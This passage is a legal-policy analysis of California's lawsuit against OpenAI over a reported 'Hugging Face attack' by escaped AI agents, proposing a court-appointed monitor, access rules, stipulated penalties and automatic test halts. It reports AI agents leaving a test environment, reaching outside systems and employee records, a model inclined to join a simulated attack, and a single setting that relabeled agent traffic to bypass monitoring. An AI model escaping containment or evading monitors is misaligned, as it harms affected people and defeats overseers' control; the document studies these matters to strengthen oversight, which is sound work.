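This does not mean that Bonta thinks OpenAI has complied. Under paragraph 23, the MOU does not affect either side's rights in other litigation, and in paragraph 28 the attorney general reserves all his rights. He can therefore sue over the Hugging Face attack without relying on the MOU and still bring a claim under it later. In return for the terms OpenAI accepted, the state gave up its objection to one transaction but released no claims over unsafe conduct.

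The choice of claims suggests that the MOU is of little use in a case like this one. It contains no promise to keep agents inside a test environment, so the escape violates none of its specific terms, and breaching the MOU would carry no civil penalties. A claim under paragraph 8 would require the state to prove what the directors considered, whereas the deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public.

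The lawsuit could still produce evidence for a claim under the MOU. In the complaint, the California Attorney General blames the attack on an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the state obtained board records showing that directors had approved risky tests to protect revenue, those records would also support a claim under paragraph 8. Records showing that nobody had told the SSC about the escaped agents would probably not prove a breach, because the MOU never required anyone to tell it.

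A settlement of the lawsuit could fix some of these weaknesses. The case is already in San Francisco Superior Court, the court designated in paragraph 24 for disputes about the MOU. The parties could ask the court to enter a consent judgment that includes the SSC's powers and binds the company as well as the nonprofit. They could also add a duty to report every loss-of-control incident to the SSC and the attorney general within a fixed number of days. OpenAI would have reason to resist, because breaking the same promises could then lead directly to contempt.

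## Choosing and equipping a monitor for an AI developer

California's MOU with OpenAI created no standing monitor, so a settlement of the state's lawsuit would have to create one. Its drafters would need to decide who selects the monitor, who pays, what the monitor may see, how often it inspects, to whom it reports, what it publishes and whether its findings bind the company. A monitor for an AI developer also needs things that a privacy assessor did not, above all access to unreleased models and the skill to test them. A few outside researchers got some of that access in 2026, and their experience is the best evidence of what a state should ask for.

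### What outsiders have found inside AI developers

Outside testers used to test nearly finished models remotely. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has let independent teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checks on a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

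In March 2026 METR tried a different method. One of its employees spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. The evaluator found that changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. The evaluator also found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

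METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days onsite and needed six. They could not query the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data. They also had so many records to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In October, METR reported on a longer examination of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which outsiders with deep access found gaps. OpenAI then widened its monitoring coverage.

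These evaluators found real faults within weeks. But both companies had invited them, so their experience is weak evidence of how a developer would treat a monitor it did not want.

OpenAI's pilot with four evaluators has produced no results yet. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit and one of the evaluators, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credited OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but concluded that it had not kept Altman's promise. The pilot's terms show what OpenAI will accept voluntarily, so drafters of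 a settlement should ask for more.

### Who selects the monitor

A company that chooses its own monitor will probably cooperate more readily, but it can choose one that asks few questions. If the state chooses alone, the monitor will be more independent, but the company may treat it as an opponent. Joint selection, as in the Meta judgment, gives each side a veto and can cause delay. For an AI developer, the state could choose and let the company object only on listed grounds. A reasonable list would be security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, the grounds on which OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff in the pilot.

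The state would have few candidates to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating frontier AI at specialized nonprofits and government institutes. It put Apollo Research's staff at about 15 to 20. According to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is now sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Six people would have been at least 30% of the staff estimated in January.

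These evaluators depend on developers for access to future models, so they may hesitate to publish findings that could jeopardize that access. In September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings.

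Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1, the forum's detailed standard, has loopholes. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Pending offers are a realistic worry. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four pilot evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

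A decree can make the monitor less dependent on the developer for access, because the developer could not shut out a court-approved monitor whose findings it disliked. The developer could still refuse to work with that organization outside the decree. To limit conflicts over future jobs, the drafters could borrow a rule from banking that bars certain senior US examiners, for one year after they leave their agency, from taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A ban on anyone with past ties to a developer would exclude too much of a small field, so Charnock and colleagues rely mainly on disclosure and managing conflicts case by case.

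### Who pays

Brundage and colleagues warn that when companies pay their own auditors, the work can become "rubber stamping", as happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list other sources of money, including insurers, regulators' funds and an industry levy, but found too little evidence to recommend one.

Working unpaid does not remove every conflict of interest. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. An evaluator funded by donations can also have a conflict through its donors, and Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 allows those donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

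Under a decree, the developer could pay a fixed yearly budget into a court-controlled account, and the court could pay the monitor from it. A fixed budget may run out during an investigation, while an unlimited one encourages the monitor to look for ever smaller problems, as critics said of Microsoft's technical committee. A basic budget with a separate reserve for incidents would limit both risks.

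### What the monitor may see

An AI monitor needs much more than the policies, interviews and sampled records that privacy assessors used.

| Access | Why the monitor needs it |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models, and copies saved during training | Warning signs can appear during training and disappear from the finished model |
| Training and test logs | They show what the training rewarded and whether a model reached the internet |
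| Internal agents' activity and permissions | The developer's monitoring may not cover every agent |
| Incident records, including near misses | They show how quickly staff noticed a problem and who decided to continue |
| Safety staff, in private | They know about exceptions and workarounds that nobody wrote down |
| Computing power, and permission to attack the safeguards | The monitor can then check the developer's claims by experiment |

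Two findings that Charnock and colleagues cite show why the first and last rows matter. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%. Such awareness can distort test results, so a monitor that sees only the finished model can be misled. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A monitor that only reruns the developer's tests would miss the same problem.

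Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as the developer's own risk staff, and granting further requests unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse. In the pilot, OpenAI decides on each further request, and Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Under a decree, a judge could settle disputes over these requests, and the monitor should keep the right to publish refusals.

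Developers have good reason to worry about this much access, because a thief with a copy of a model's weights could run the model without safeguards. A monitor who works onsite reduces that danger, since they can test the model on the company's machines without ever holding a copy. The European Central Bank's inspectors work similarly, with read-only access to a bank's systems from a lockable room.

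Trade secrets are harder to protect, since an evaluator cannot forget how a developer trains its models. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a competitor would help. But if strict security rules require an escort and the company's approval for every test, the company can see what the monitor is looking for and slow its work.

The developer may also fear that other plaintiffs will obtain the monitor's records. A federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. California could agree to keep such records confidential, but it should not accept terms that stop it from using them to enforce the decree.

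### How often the monitor looks

The reviews that the FTC's orders require every two years would be far too slow for an AI developer. The most thorough alternative is to keep monitors on site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and federal examiners work continuously inside the largest banks.

Charnock and colleagues recommend the same for AI developers. A permanent monitor is expensive, takes scarce people away from other work, and may grow too friendly with the staff it sees every day. Rotating evaluators would help with the last problem, but each new one has to learn the developer's systems. Instead, the monitor's colleagues who work elsewhere could review the findings.

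A permanent presence also makes surprise tests practical, because a resident monitor already has the vetting, devices and escorts needed to start. Inspectors who arrived unannounced at an AI developer would have to arrange these first, which would spoil the surprise.

Reviews that start after an incident need fewer people, but they usually depend on the developer to report it. The monitor should therefore be able to read the incident log directly.

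### To whom the monitor reports

A corporate monitor normally reports to both the company and the government. *Independent Corporate Compliance Monitors as Vehicles for Restoring Social License* calls this a "split allegiance" that makes it unclear whose agent the monitor is. Engineers can fix a flaw fastest if they hear about it first, and they may speak more freely to someone who is not reporting to the lawyers suing their employer. But if the monitor reports only to the company, the government has nothing to enforce.

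For voluntary programs, Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting problems to a senior safety employee first, then to the board, and to the government only in exceptional cases. But the state is a party to a decree, so the attorney general should hear about a serious weakness when the company does. The monitor should still withhold the names of employees who spoke in confidence.

In the pilot, the SSC will receive Transluce's complete findings, which the MOU alone would not guarantee. Transluce does not list either attorney general as a recipient.

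### What the monitor publishes

Veronica Root Martinez, a Duke University law professor, has studied corporate monitors for more than a decade. *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports*, which she wrote as Veronica Root, sets out the main arguments for and against publishing monitors' reports. Publication adds an outside check on the company's efforts, while confidentiality encourages employees to speak frankly. She noted that courts had for years appeared to defer to the government on whether reports should be secret. She later proposed public reporting of monitorships' outcomes, according to Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023).

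Reporting outcomes would suit AI well, because counts of tests and unfixed weaknesses inform the public without explaining how to exploit anything.

OpenAI's pilot is much more restrictive in one respect. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which matters because unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumor, but it also lets the company hold back the accounts that an outsider would find hardest to verify. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

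OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is fair for a flaw that attackers could use, as long as it has a fixed limit.

Redactions need limits too. In Apollo's pilot, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Developers had more control over disclosure in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies shared their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

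### Whether the findings bind the developer

A monitor that can only advise is easier for a developer to accept, and advice is often enough. Anthropic fixed the lack of monitoring on its agents within a day, although METR's report describes no formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused. Binding power matters when a fix would hurt the developer's business, for example by delaying a major release.

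A monitor with full control over such decisions could make a serious mistake, and after approving a safeguard it would have a reason to defend that safeguard later. It would be better for the monitor's findings to bind the developer unless the developer challenges them before a judge within a few days. The judge would then need to decide quickly, with the monitor's test records as evidence.

### What standards and research can offer

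A decree cannot simply require an audit "to professional standards", because AI auditing has few such standards. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer. In January, they called this the peak of current practice. They recommend the second level for the leading developers, where the auditor has more access to non-public information and pays more attention to the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth. A state should therefore assume that a determined developer could hide something from even a good monitor, which makes reports from employees more important.

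Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and Brundage and colleagues want a national body to hold auditors accountable. But Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. For now, the decree has to specify what the monitor must test.

Research on corporate monitors gives drafters limited guidance. The law professor D. Gordon Smith, in a review of Root's work, emphasized her view that no single set of rules on secrecy, court involvement or duties suits every monitorship. Martinez (2026), in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, calls monitors "neither a panacea nor a mere compliance formality". She warns that they could become expensive and merely symbolic without better selection and meaningful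 measures of whether companies change their behavior. She also recommends teams with legal, industry and organizational expertise. An AI monitor needs that mix because OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July involved human as well as technical factors.

A decree could produce some of the missing evidence. In the first quarter, before any repairs, the monitor could measure how many staged breakouts the developer catches, then repeat the test later with new breakouts of similar difficulty.

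### A specimen monitor clause

The terms below, which neither side has proposed, would add a monitor to the safety clauses drafted earlier for OpenAI and use the same definition of a covered model. A "serious weakness" is a fault that lets an agent leave its test environment, act without OpenAI recording it, or disable a safeguard.

1. **Selection.** Within 30 days of the decree, the attorney general must name a monitor to serve as long as OpenAI's safety duties last. OpenAI may object within ten days, only over a specific security risk or conflict of interest, and the judge decides.
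2. **Independence.** Nobody on the monitor's team may have done paid work for a frontier AI developer in the past year, own a stake in one, or discuss a job with one while serving. For a year afterward, they may not work for OpenAI or its competitors. The monitor must disclose its major donors and any stakes in AI developers that those donors report to it.
3. **Payment.** OpenAI must pay the agreed annual budget, plus a 25% reserve for incidents, into an account that the court controls.
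4. **Access.** OpenAI must give the monitor the access its own senior safety staff have to covered models, saved training copies, logs, agent records and incident reports. The monitor may interview any employee in private and run its own tests with an agreed amount of computing power. OpenAI must answer any further request within two working days and explain a refusal in writing to the monitor and the attorney general.
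5. **Security.** The monitor must work on OpenAI's premises and devices, and may not remove model weights or source code.
6. **Timing.** At least two members of the team must work onsite every week. They may test safeguards without notice. OpenAI must tell them about any loss-of-control incident within 24 hours of discovering it.
7. **Reports.** The monitor must report a serious weakness to OpenAI's head of safety, the SSC and the attorney general within 24 hours of confirming it. It must send all three a full report every quarter.
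8. **Publication.** Within 30 days of each full report, the monitor must publish a version that lists its tests, every access request OpenAI refused, and the age of each unfixed serious weakness. OpenAI may request redactions for security, privacy or trade secrets. The monitor decides, and OpenAI may appeal to the judge before publication. The monitor may withhold details of an unfixed flaw for up to 60 days.
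9. **Effect.** OpenAI must fix a serious weakness within 14 days or ask the judge for more time. If an agent has left its test environment, the monitor may order OpenAI to stop the test for up to seven days, and the judge may extend the order. A favorable report does not prove that OpenAI complied.

OpenAI would probably object most to letting the monitor stop tests. If California had to give something up, it could concede that power and ask the judge for an emergency order when necessary. It should keep the access terms, because the monitor and the judge can't act on a problem that only the company can see.

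### Signs that monitoring has become a formality

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not amount to much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. An attorney general's office could look for these signs every quarter:

- The monitor's conclusions rest mainly on interviews and company documents, with few tests of its own.
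- OpenAI often refuses or delays access requests, or the monitor has stopped making them.
- OpenAI's staff know the date of every test in advance.
- The monitor learns about incidents from the news or from victims.
- Reports on a model arrive after its release.
- In a whole year, no finding has delayed, changed or stopped anything.
- The same weakness returns after OpenAI has reported it fixed.
- Evaluators regularly leave for jobs at AI developers once their waiting period ends.
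- The monitor misses a harmless fault that the state and a few OpenAI engineers planted to test it.

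## Punishing a breach in time

A monitor can report a breach within hours, but the usual penalties take much longer to impose. Facebook and Twitter each paid their penalties more than six years after the conduct at issue began. A safety decree therefore needs sanctions that take effect while a dangerous test is still running, as well as penalties large enough to discourage the next breach.

### From a warning to a penalty

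Enforcement often starts with a warning. Some agreements contain a notice-and-cure clause, which gives the company a fixed time to fix a breach before the government can seek a penalty. Such a clause is reasonable for a late report or an incomplete log, but it can work badly when the company profits from continuing the breach.

In 1971 the magazine publisher Reader's Digest accepted an FTC consent order that banned "simulated checks" in its sweepstakes mailings. Two years later it mailed millions of "travel checks" that seemed to promise $100 a month for life. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association Inc*, Hunter (1981) recounts that an FTC lawyer told the company in April 1973 that the checks clearly violated the order. In May the company promised to stop after June 30, and it mailed more than four million before that date.

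An AI decree should give the developer time to correct paperwork mistakes. If the breach concerns containment, the developer should have to stop the test before repairing the fault.

When a warning fails, the government has four other options:

- **Contempt.** It asks the judge who entered the decree to find that the company disobeyed it.
- **Civil penalties.** For an FTC order, the agency refers the case to the Department of Justice and can sue in federal court by itself if the department does not act within 45 days.
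- **Stipulated penalties.** The company owes a sum that the decree set in advance, so the government has to prove the breach but not the right amount.
- **A new settlement.** Google, Facebook and Twitter all resolved their alleged violations this way. It is faster than a trial and can produce better terms, but a company that expects it may see a breach as the start of another negotiation.

A contested penalty case can be very slow. The government sued Reader's Digest in July 1975, won on liability in 1978 and obtained a penalty in 1980. The company's appeal failed in August 1981, eight years after the first illegal mailing. The case had no jury, and the appeals court thought one would cause "unwarranted delays". In 1987 the Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States*, a pollution case, that a defendant facing civil penalties in federal court has a right to a jury on liability. A company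 could now probably demand a jury if the facts were in dispute, so precise records of what happened would save time and strengthen the government's case.

### How clear a breach must be for contempt

Contempt requires clear and convincing evidence that the company disobeyed a clear order, whereas most civil claims only have to be more likely true than not.

In 2019, the Supreme Court held that a judge may find contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. A bankruptcy court order had freed Bradley Taggart from his earlier debts, but his opponents in a business lawsuit then tried to collect legal fees from him, believing that the order did not cover those fees. According to Justia's *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a lower court had held that a sincere belief of this kind prevented a finding of contempt even if it was unreasonable. The Supreme Court rejected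 that rule, along with a standard close to strict liability, under which almost any violation would be contempt. The decision was unanimous, according to Willamette Law Online's *Taggart v. Lorenzen, Executor of the Estate Of Brown* (2019).

*Taggart* was a bankruptcy case, but the Court took its standard from the general law of contempt. Good intentions alone therefore would not be a defense for a developer, although they might reduce the sanction. A reasonable reading of the decree would be a defense, even if it was mistaken. Suppose a decree banned "direct internet access" during tests, and an agent got out through an internal software tool that had its own connection. The developer could fairly argue that this access was indirect. A ban on "any route to the internet" would rule out that argument.

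The justices also worried that a stricter rule would push people to ask a court for permission before acting, which would add cost and delay. But the state may want some delay before a dangerous AI test. If a developer is unsure whether a term covers a planned test, the decree could require it to ask the attorney general first, and to go to the judge if they disagree. Running the test without asking would then be a clear breach, even if the term turned out not to cover the test.

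Contempt would be a weaker threat in a settlement of California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because that case is in state court. California generally limits the fine to $1,000 for each act of contempt, and its courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt to punish contempt. The state's unfair competition statutes also allow a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A year-long breach would cost at most $2.19 million if a judge counted one violation per day. California should therefore insist on much larger stipulated penalties in the decree.

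### Who can demand enforcement

Outsiders usually cannot make the government enforce its settlements. In January 2012, three months after its Buzz order became final, Google announced that it would combine each user's data across its services from March 1. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), whose complaint had preceded the FTC's original investigation, believed this would violate the order and sued the FTC on February 8 to make it act.

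The judge dismissed the case 16 days later. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Trade Commission*, Amy Berman Jackson (2012) reasoned that an agency has to weigh its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning, and that courts generally leave those choices to the agency. EPIC relied on the FTC Act's statement that a violator "shall forfeit and pay" a penalty, but Jackson replied that those words impose a duty on the violator, not the FTC. She expressed no view on whether Google's plan broke the order, and said EPIC's concerns "may well be legitimate".

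The FTC filed its defense on the day the Wall Street Journal reported Google's tracking of Safari users, as EPIC (2012) pointed out. The agency penalized Google for the tracking within six months. Its wish to choose its own cases therefore did not mean that it would never enforce the order, but EPIC had no remedy if the agency chose wrongly.

A state attorney general has similar freedom to ignore a breach. The drafters of an AI decree can reduce this risk by giving a second state the right to enforce it, or by letting the monitor take a serious breach straight to the judge. They could also copy Microsoft's second decree, which let the judge act without a request from either side. A milder option is to require the attorney general to publish a reason for not acting within 30 days of a monitor's report.

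### How the unit of counting decides the penalty

In July 2026 the eCFR still listed the 2025 maximum penalty of $53,088 for violating an FTC order. Agencies normally raise such penalties every year, but the Federal Maritime Commission explained in a Federal Register (2026) notice that 2026 had no cost-of-living adjustment.

The number of violations affects the total penalty far more than the amount charged for each. A breach that lasted 425 days, about as long as Microsoft's European browser-choice screen was missing, and affected a million users could count as 425 violations if counted by day or a million if counted by user.

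| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole breach | 1 | $53,088 |
| Each day | 425 | $22.6 million |
| Each affected user | 1,000,000 | $53.1 billion |

The conduct and the law are identical in all three rows. Counting users instead of days makes the maximum more than 2,300 times as large.

Courts have counted violations in different ways. In the Reader's Digest case, each letter was a separate violation, for a total of 17,940,521. When the government sued the J.B. Williams Company over eleven television advertisements, it counted each of their 100 broadcasts and asked for $500,000 from each defendant, based on the maximum of $5,000 per violation then in force, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States v. JB Williams Company, Inc* (1973). *United States v. Danube Carpet Mills Inc* records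 only seven violations, at $3,500 each, by a carpet maker that broke an FTC agreement on flammability.

A high count of violations can raise the maximum penalty into the billions, but the maximum is a poor guide to what a company will pay, because the judge can set any amount up to it. Reader's Digest paid $1.75 million, or about ten cents a letter. At $5,000 a letter, the maximum for violations before mid-November 1973, it would have owed nearly $90 billion.

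Counting one violation per affected user makes sense when a company misleads a million people. But an AI agent that escapes during an internal test may affect no users, so a judge might instead count days, tests, agents or hostile actions. A decree can define the unit in advance, for example as each test the developer starts without the required check, or each minute a test runs past the deadline for stopping it.

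#### What the penalties cost the companies

Most past penalties were small relative to annual revenue. Google's $22.5 million penalty in 2012 was about 0.06% of its revenue for the previous year, or roughly five hours of revenue. Microsoft's European fine was 1%, Twitter's $150 million penalty was about 3%, and Facebook's penalty was 9%, or 33 days of revenue.

A company's revenue indicates how easily it can pay a penalty, but deterrence depends on what it gains from the breach and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose that skipping a month of safety tests is worth $100 million to a developer, and that it expects a 25% chance of being caught. A penalty below $400 million would leave it better off on average. If a monitor with direct access raised the chance of detection to 80%, a penalty of $125 million would remove the expected gain. Better monitoring can therefore partly substitute for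 a larger penalty, and it is probably easier to negotiate.

### How long past penalties took

The next table shows how long the government took to impose a sanction in the four technology cases. For the three FTC cases, the sanction date is the day the settlement was announced. Courts approved the Google and Facebook settlements later.

| Case | Breach began | Became public | Sanction | Breach to sanction | Publicity to sanction |
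|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011 at the earliest | February 2012 | August 2012 | Up to 10 months | 6 months |
| Microsoft (Europe) | May 2011 | July 2012 | March 2013 | 22 months | 8 months |
| Facebook | December 2012 | March 2018 | July 2019 | 6 years 7 months | 16 months |
| Twitter | May 2013 | October 2019 | May 2022 | 9 years | 2 years 7 months |

Facebook's last column would be much longer if it started with the Guardian's first report on Cambridge Analytica, in December 2015.

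Most of the delay in the Facebook and Twitter cases came before the public knew about the conduct, and a good monitor could have shortened it. But even after exposure, the fastest sanction took six months. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, and California then took about four months to sue. By the time a court orders a penalty, a developer may have replaced the model involved more than once.

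A decree would save some of that time, since the state would already have a court order and a right to the records. An ordinary penalty case would still be too slow to affect an attack in progress, so stopping the current danger would require a different tool. The delay is tolerable if the penalty only has to deter future breaches, because a fine can deter companies even if they expect to pay it in two years.

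### Boeing and the agreement it broke

The technology cases were about privacy and competition. Boeing's agreement with the Department of Justice is the closest comparison for a breach that could kill people. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about changes to a flight control system.

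The same day, prosecutors filed a deferred prosecution agreement with Boeing, in which they promised to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to maintain a program to prevent and detect fraud for three years. On January 5, 2024, two days before that period ended, a panel called a door plug blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died.

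The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* gives the dates of what followed:

- **May 14, 2024:** The department tells the court that Boeing broke the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud program.
- **July 2024:** Boeing agrees to plead guilty.
- **December 5, 2024:** Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea agreement.
- **May 29, 2025:** The department and Boeing sign a new agreement, under which the department will not prosecute.
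- **November 6, 2025:** O'Connor grants the department's request to dismiss the charge.
- **March 31, 2026:** An appeals court rejects the challenges brought by victims' families.

The breach finding concerned fraud prevention, and the department's chronology does not mention the door plug. A program designed to stop employees from deceiving a regulator may do little to ensure that a factory installs every bolt. Similarly, whether a developer keeps a similar agreement about honest reporting might reveal little about whether its AI agents are contained.

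The government already had the proof it needed to act against Boeing. The company had agreed that the government alone would decide whether it had broken their agreement, and its chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession. In *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, Judge O'Connor called the Justice Department's concern about losing at trial "unserious".

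He also objected that the 2025 agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of passengers. He had rejected the 2024 plea partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor, and the new agreement replaced the monitor with a consultant whom Boeing would choose. He dismissed the charge anyway, because the law let him refuse only in narrow circumstances, such as bad faith by the prosecutors, and he found none.

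The department defended the agreement as replacing an uncertain result with a certain one. It cited the maximum fine the statute allowed, more money for the victims' families, and Boeing's progress on compliance. Some of the families supported the agreement. The deal cost Boeing about $1.1 billion, less than 2% of its 2024 revenue.

Like EPIC, the families who objected were unsuccessful. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit ruled that their challenge to the original agreement was premature. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), it held that the challenge was moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from the agreement. Their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had first called the families too early and then called them too late.

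A civil consent decree avoids part of this problem because it remains a court order after a breach. The drafters should still state that a breach does not end any of the developer's duties, and that any replacement agreement needs the judge's approval. Otherwise the developer might use its own breach to negotiate weaker monitoring, as Boeing in effect did.

### Punishing a company the government needs

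Boeing is one of two companies that build most of the world's large airliners, and a major supplier to the US military. A criminal conviction could have put some of its government contracts at risk. The department did not give this as its reason for dropping the case, so we can only infer whether it played a part. But prosecutors have had reason for caution since the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a 2002 conviction that the Supreme Court overturned three years later.

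A frontier AI developer could gain similar protection once hospitals, banks and government agencies depend on its models. A threat to shut the company down would then be hard to believe, and officials might hesitate to impose even a long ban on new releases.

Governments have punished important companies, but they seem much more willing to fine such a company than to interrupt what it supplies. Facebook paid $5 billion, and the European Commission fined Microsoft when most of the world's office computers ran Windows.

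The response to the door plug accident suggests a way around this. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 similar aircraft the next day, while the Department of Justice took four months to announce that Boeing had breached their agreement. Airlines needed those planes, but the FAA could ground one type of aircraft until inspectors had checked it and leave the rest of Boeing's business alone. An AI decree needs similarly limited sanctions, such as stopping one test, delaying one model or withdrawing permissions from one group of agents. The state is more likely to use a sanction that doesn't affect the developer's existing customers.

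### Sanctions that work within days

**Automatic halts** are the fastest option. The decree lists events that require the developer to stop a test immediately, such as an agent reaching the internet or disabling its monitoring, and nobody has to prove fault first. Two representatives introduced a related bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. A decree could also require the developer to use those means.

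A halt depends on detection, which is its main weakness. If every detected escape stopped valuable work and also brought a fine, a developer would have a reason to look less carefully. The decree should therefore not penalize an escape that the developer detects, stops and reports on time, but should heavily penalize late halts and concealed incidents.

**Interim court orders** take days. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the full case. In federal court, the judge weighs the government's chance of winning, the risk of irreparable harm, the harm to others and the public interest. Jackson took 16 days to decide EPIC's emergency request. Courts can schedule a hearing sooner. In a private suit against OpenAI, a woman filed her complaint on April 9, 2026, and her request for a restraining order was set for hearing on April 13, according to *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex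 Parte Application* (2026).

California's courts make it somewhat easier for public officials to obtain such orders. If the state sues under a law that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company, which can then try to prove otherwise. A decree could also help by naming a judge or referee for urgent disputes and recording the developer's agreement that certain breaches cause irreparable harm. The judge would still decide whether the harm was irreparable, but the developer would find it awkward to argue that it wasn't.

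**Escrowed funds** let the state collect a penalty before any dispute over it is resolved. The developer deposits money with a neutral holder when it signs the agreement. If the monitor certifies a listed breach, the holder pays the stipulated penalty to the state within days, and the developer can then ask the judge for a refund. Because the penalty has already been paid, the developer has no reason to prolong the dispute. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is out of proportion to the likely harm, so the drafters should explain how they arrived at the figure. The developer must also refill the deposit after each payment so that it can cover penalties for later breaches.

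**Personal certification** can work before a breach if the decree requires it at the right time. Facebook's chief executive certifies compliance every quarter, but for a dangerous test that could be three months too late. Requiring a signature before each high-risk test would make a named person check that the safeguards were in place. Courts have already held individuals responsible under FTC agreements. The carpet maker's president, for example, was a party to its agreement, and the court ordered both him and the company to pay. The Florida Attorney General's Office is suing to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Recklessness is difficult to prove, but a false signed statement would give the state a specific document to challenge. The signer should be someone who can inspect the test, because a chief executive would have to rely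 on subordinates' reports.

These tools work best in sequence. The schedule below builds on the specimen clauses for OpenAI and shows how a decree could apply the tools after OpenAI detects an escaped agent.

| Time after detection | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | OpenAI has stopped the model and every program it started | Nobody, because the duty is automatic |
| 24 hours | OpenAI has given the monitor and the attorney general the system's records of the halt | Nobody, because the duty is automatic |
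| 3 days | If the halt was late, the holder of the escrowed funds pays the stipulated penalty | The monitor certifies the delay |
| 7 days | The monitor's power to keep the test stopped runs out | The judge decides whether to extend the stop |
| 30 days | OpenAI's time to seek a refund of the penalty runs out | The judge decides any dispute |

A contempt motion or a larger penalty case could follow in the next few months, when speed matters less. The schedule does not require anyone to decide within a week whether OpenAI was negligent, the kind of dispute that slowed earlier cases.

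### Harm that no penalty can reverse

Even an immediate fine cannot undo some kinds of damage. In *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, Stanciuc (2026) reports the state's allegation that escaped agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Nobody can make copied data secret again. A model that copied itself to computers outside the developer's control, or helped someone release a dangerous virus, could cause far worse harm. If the damage exceeded everything the developer owned, the developer could not pay for all of it, and the threat of a larger penalty would add no deterrence.

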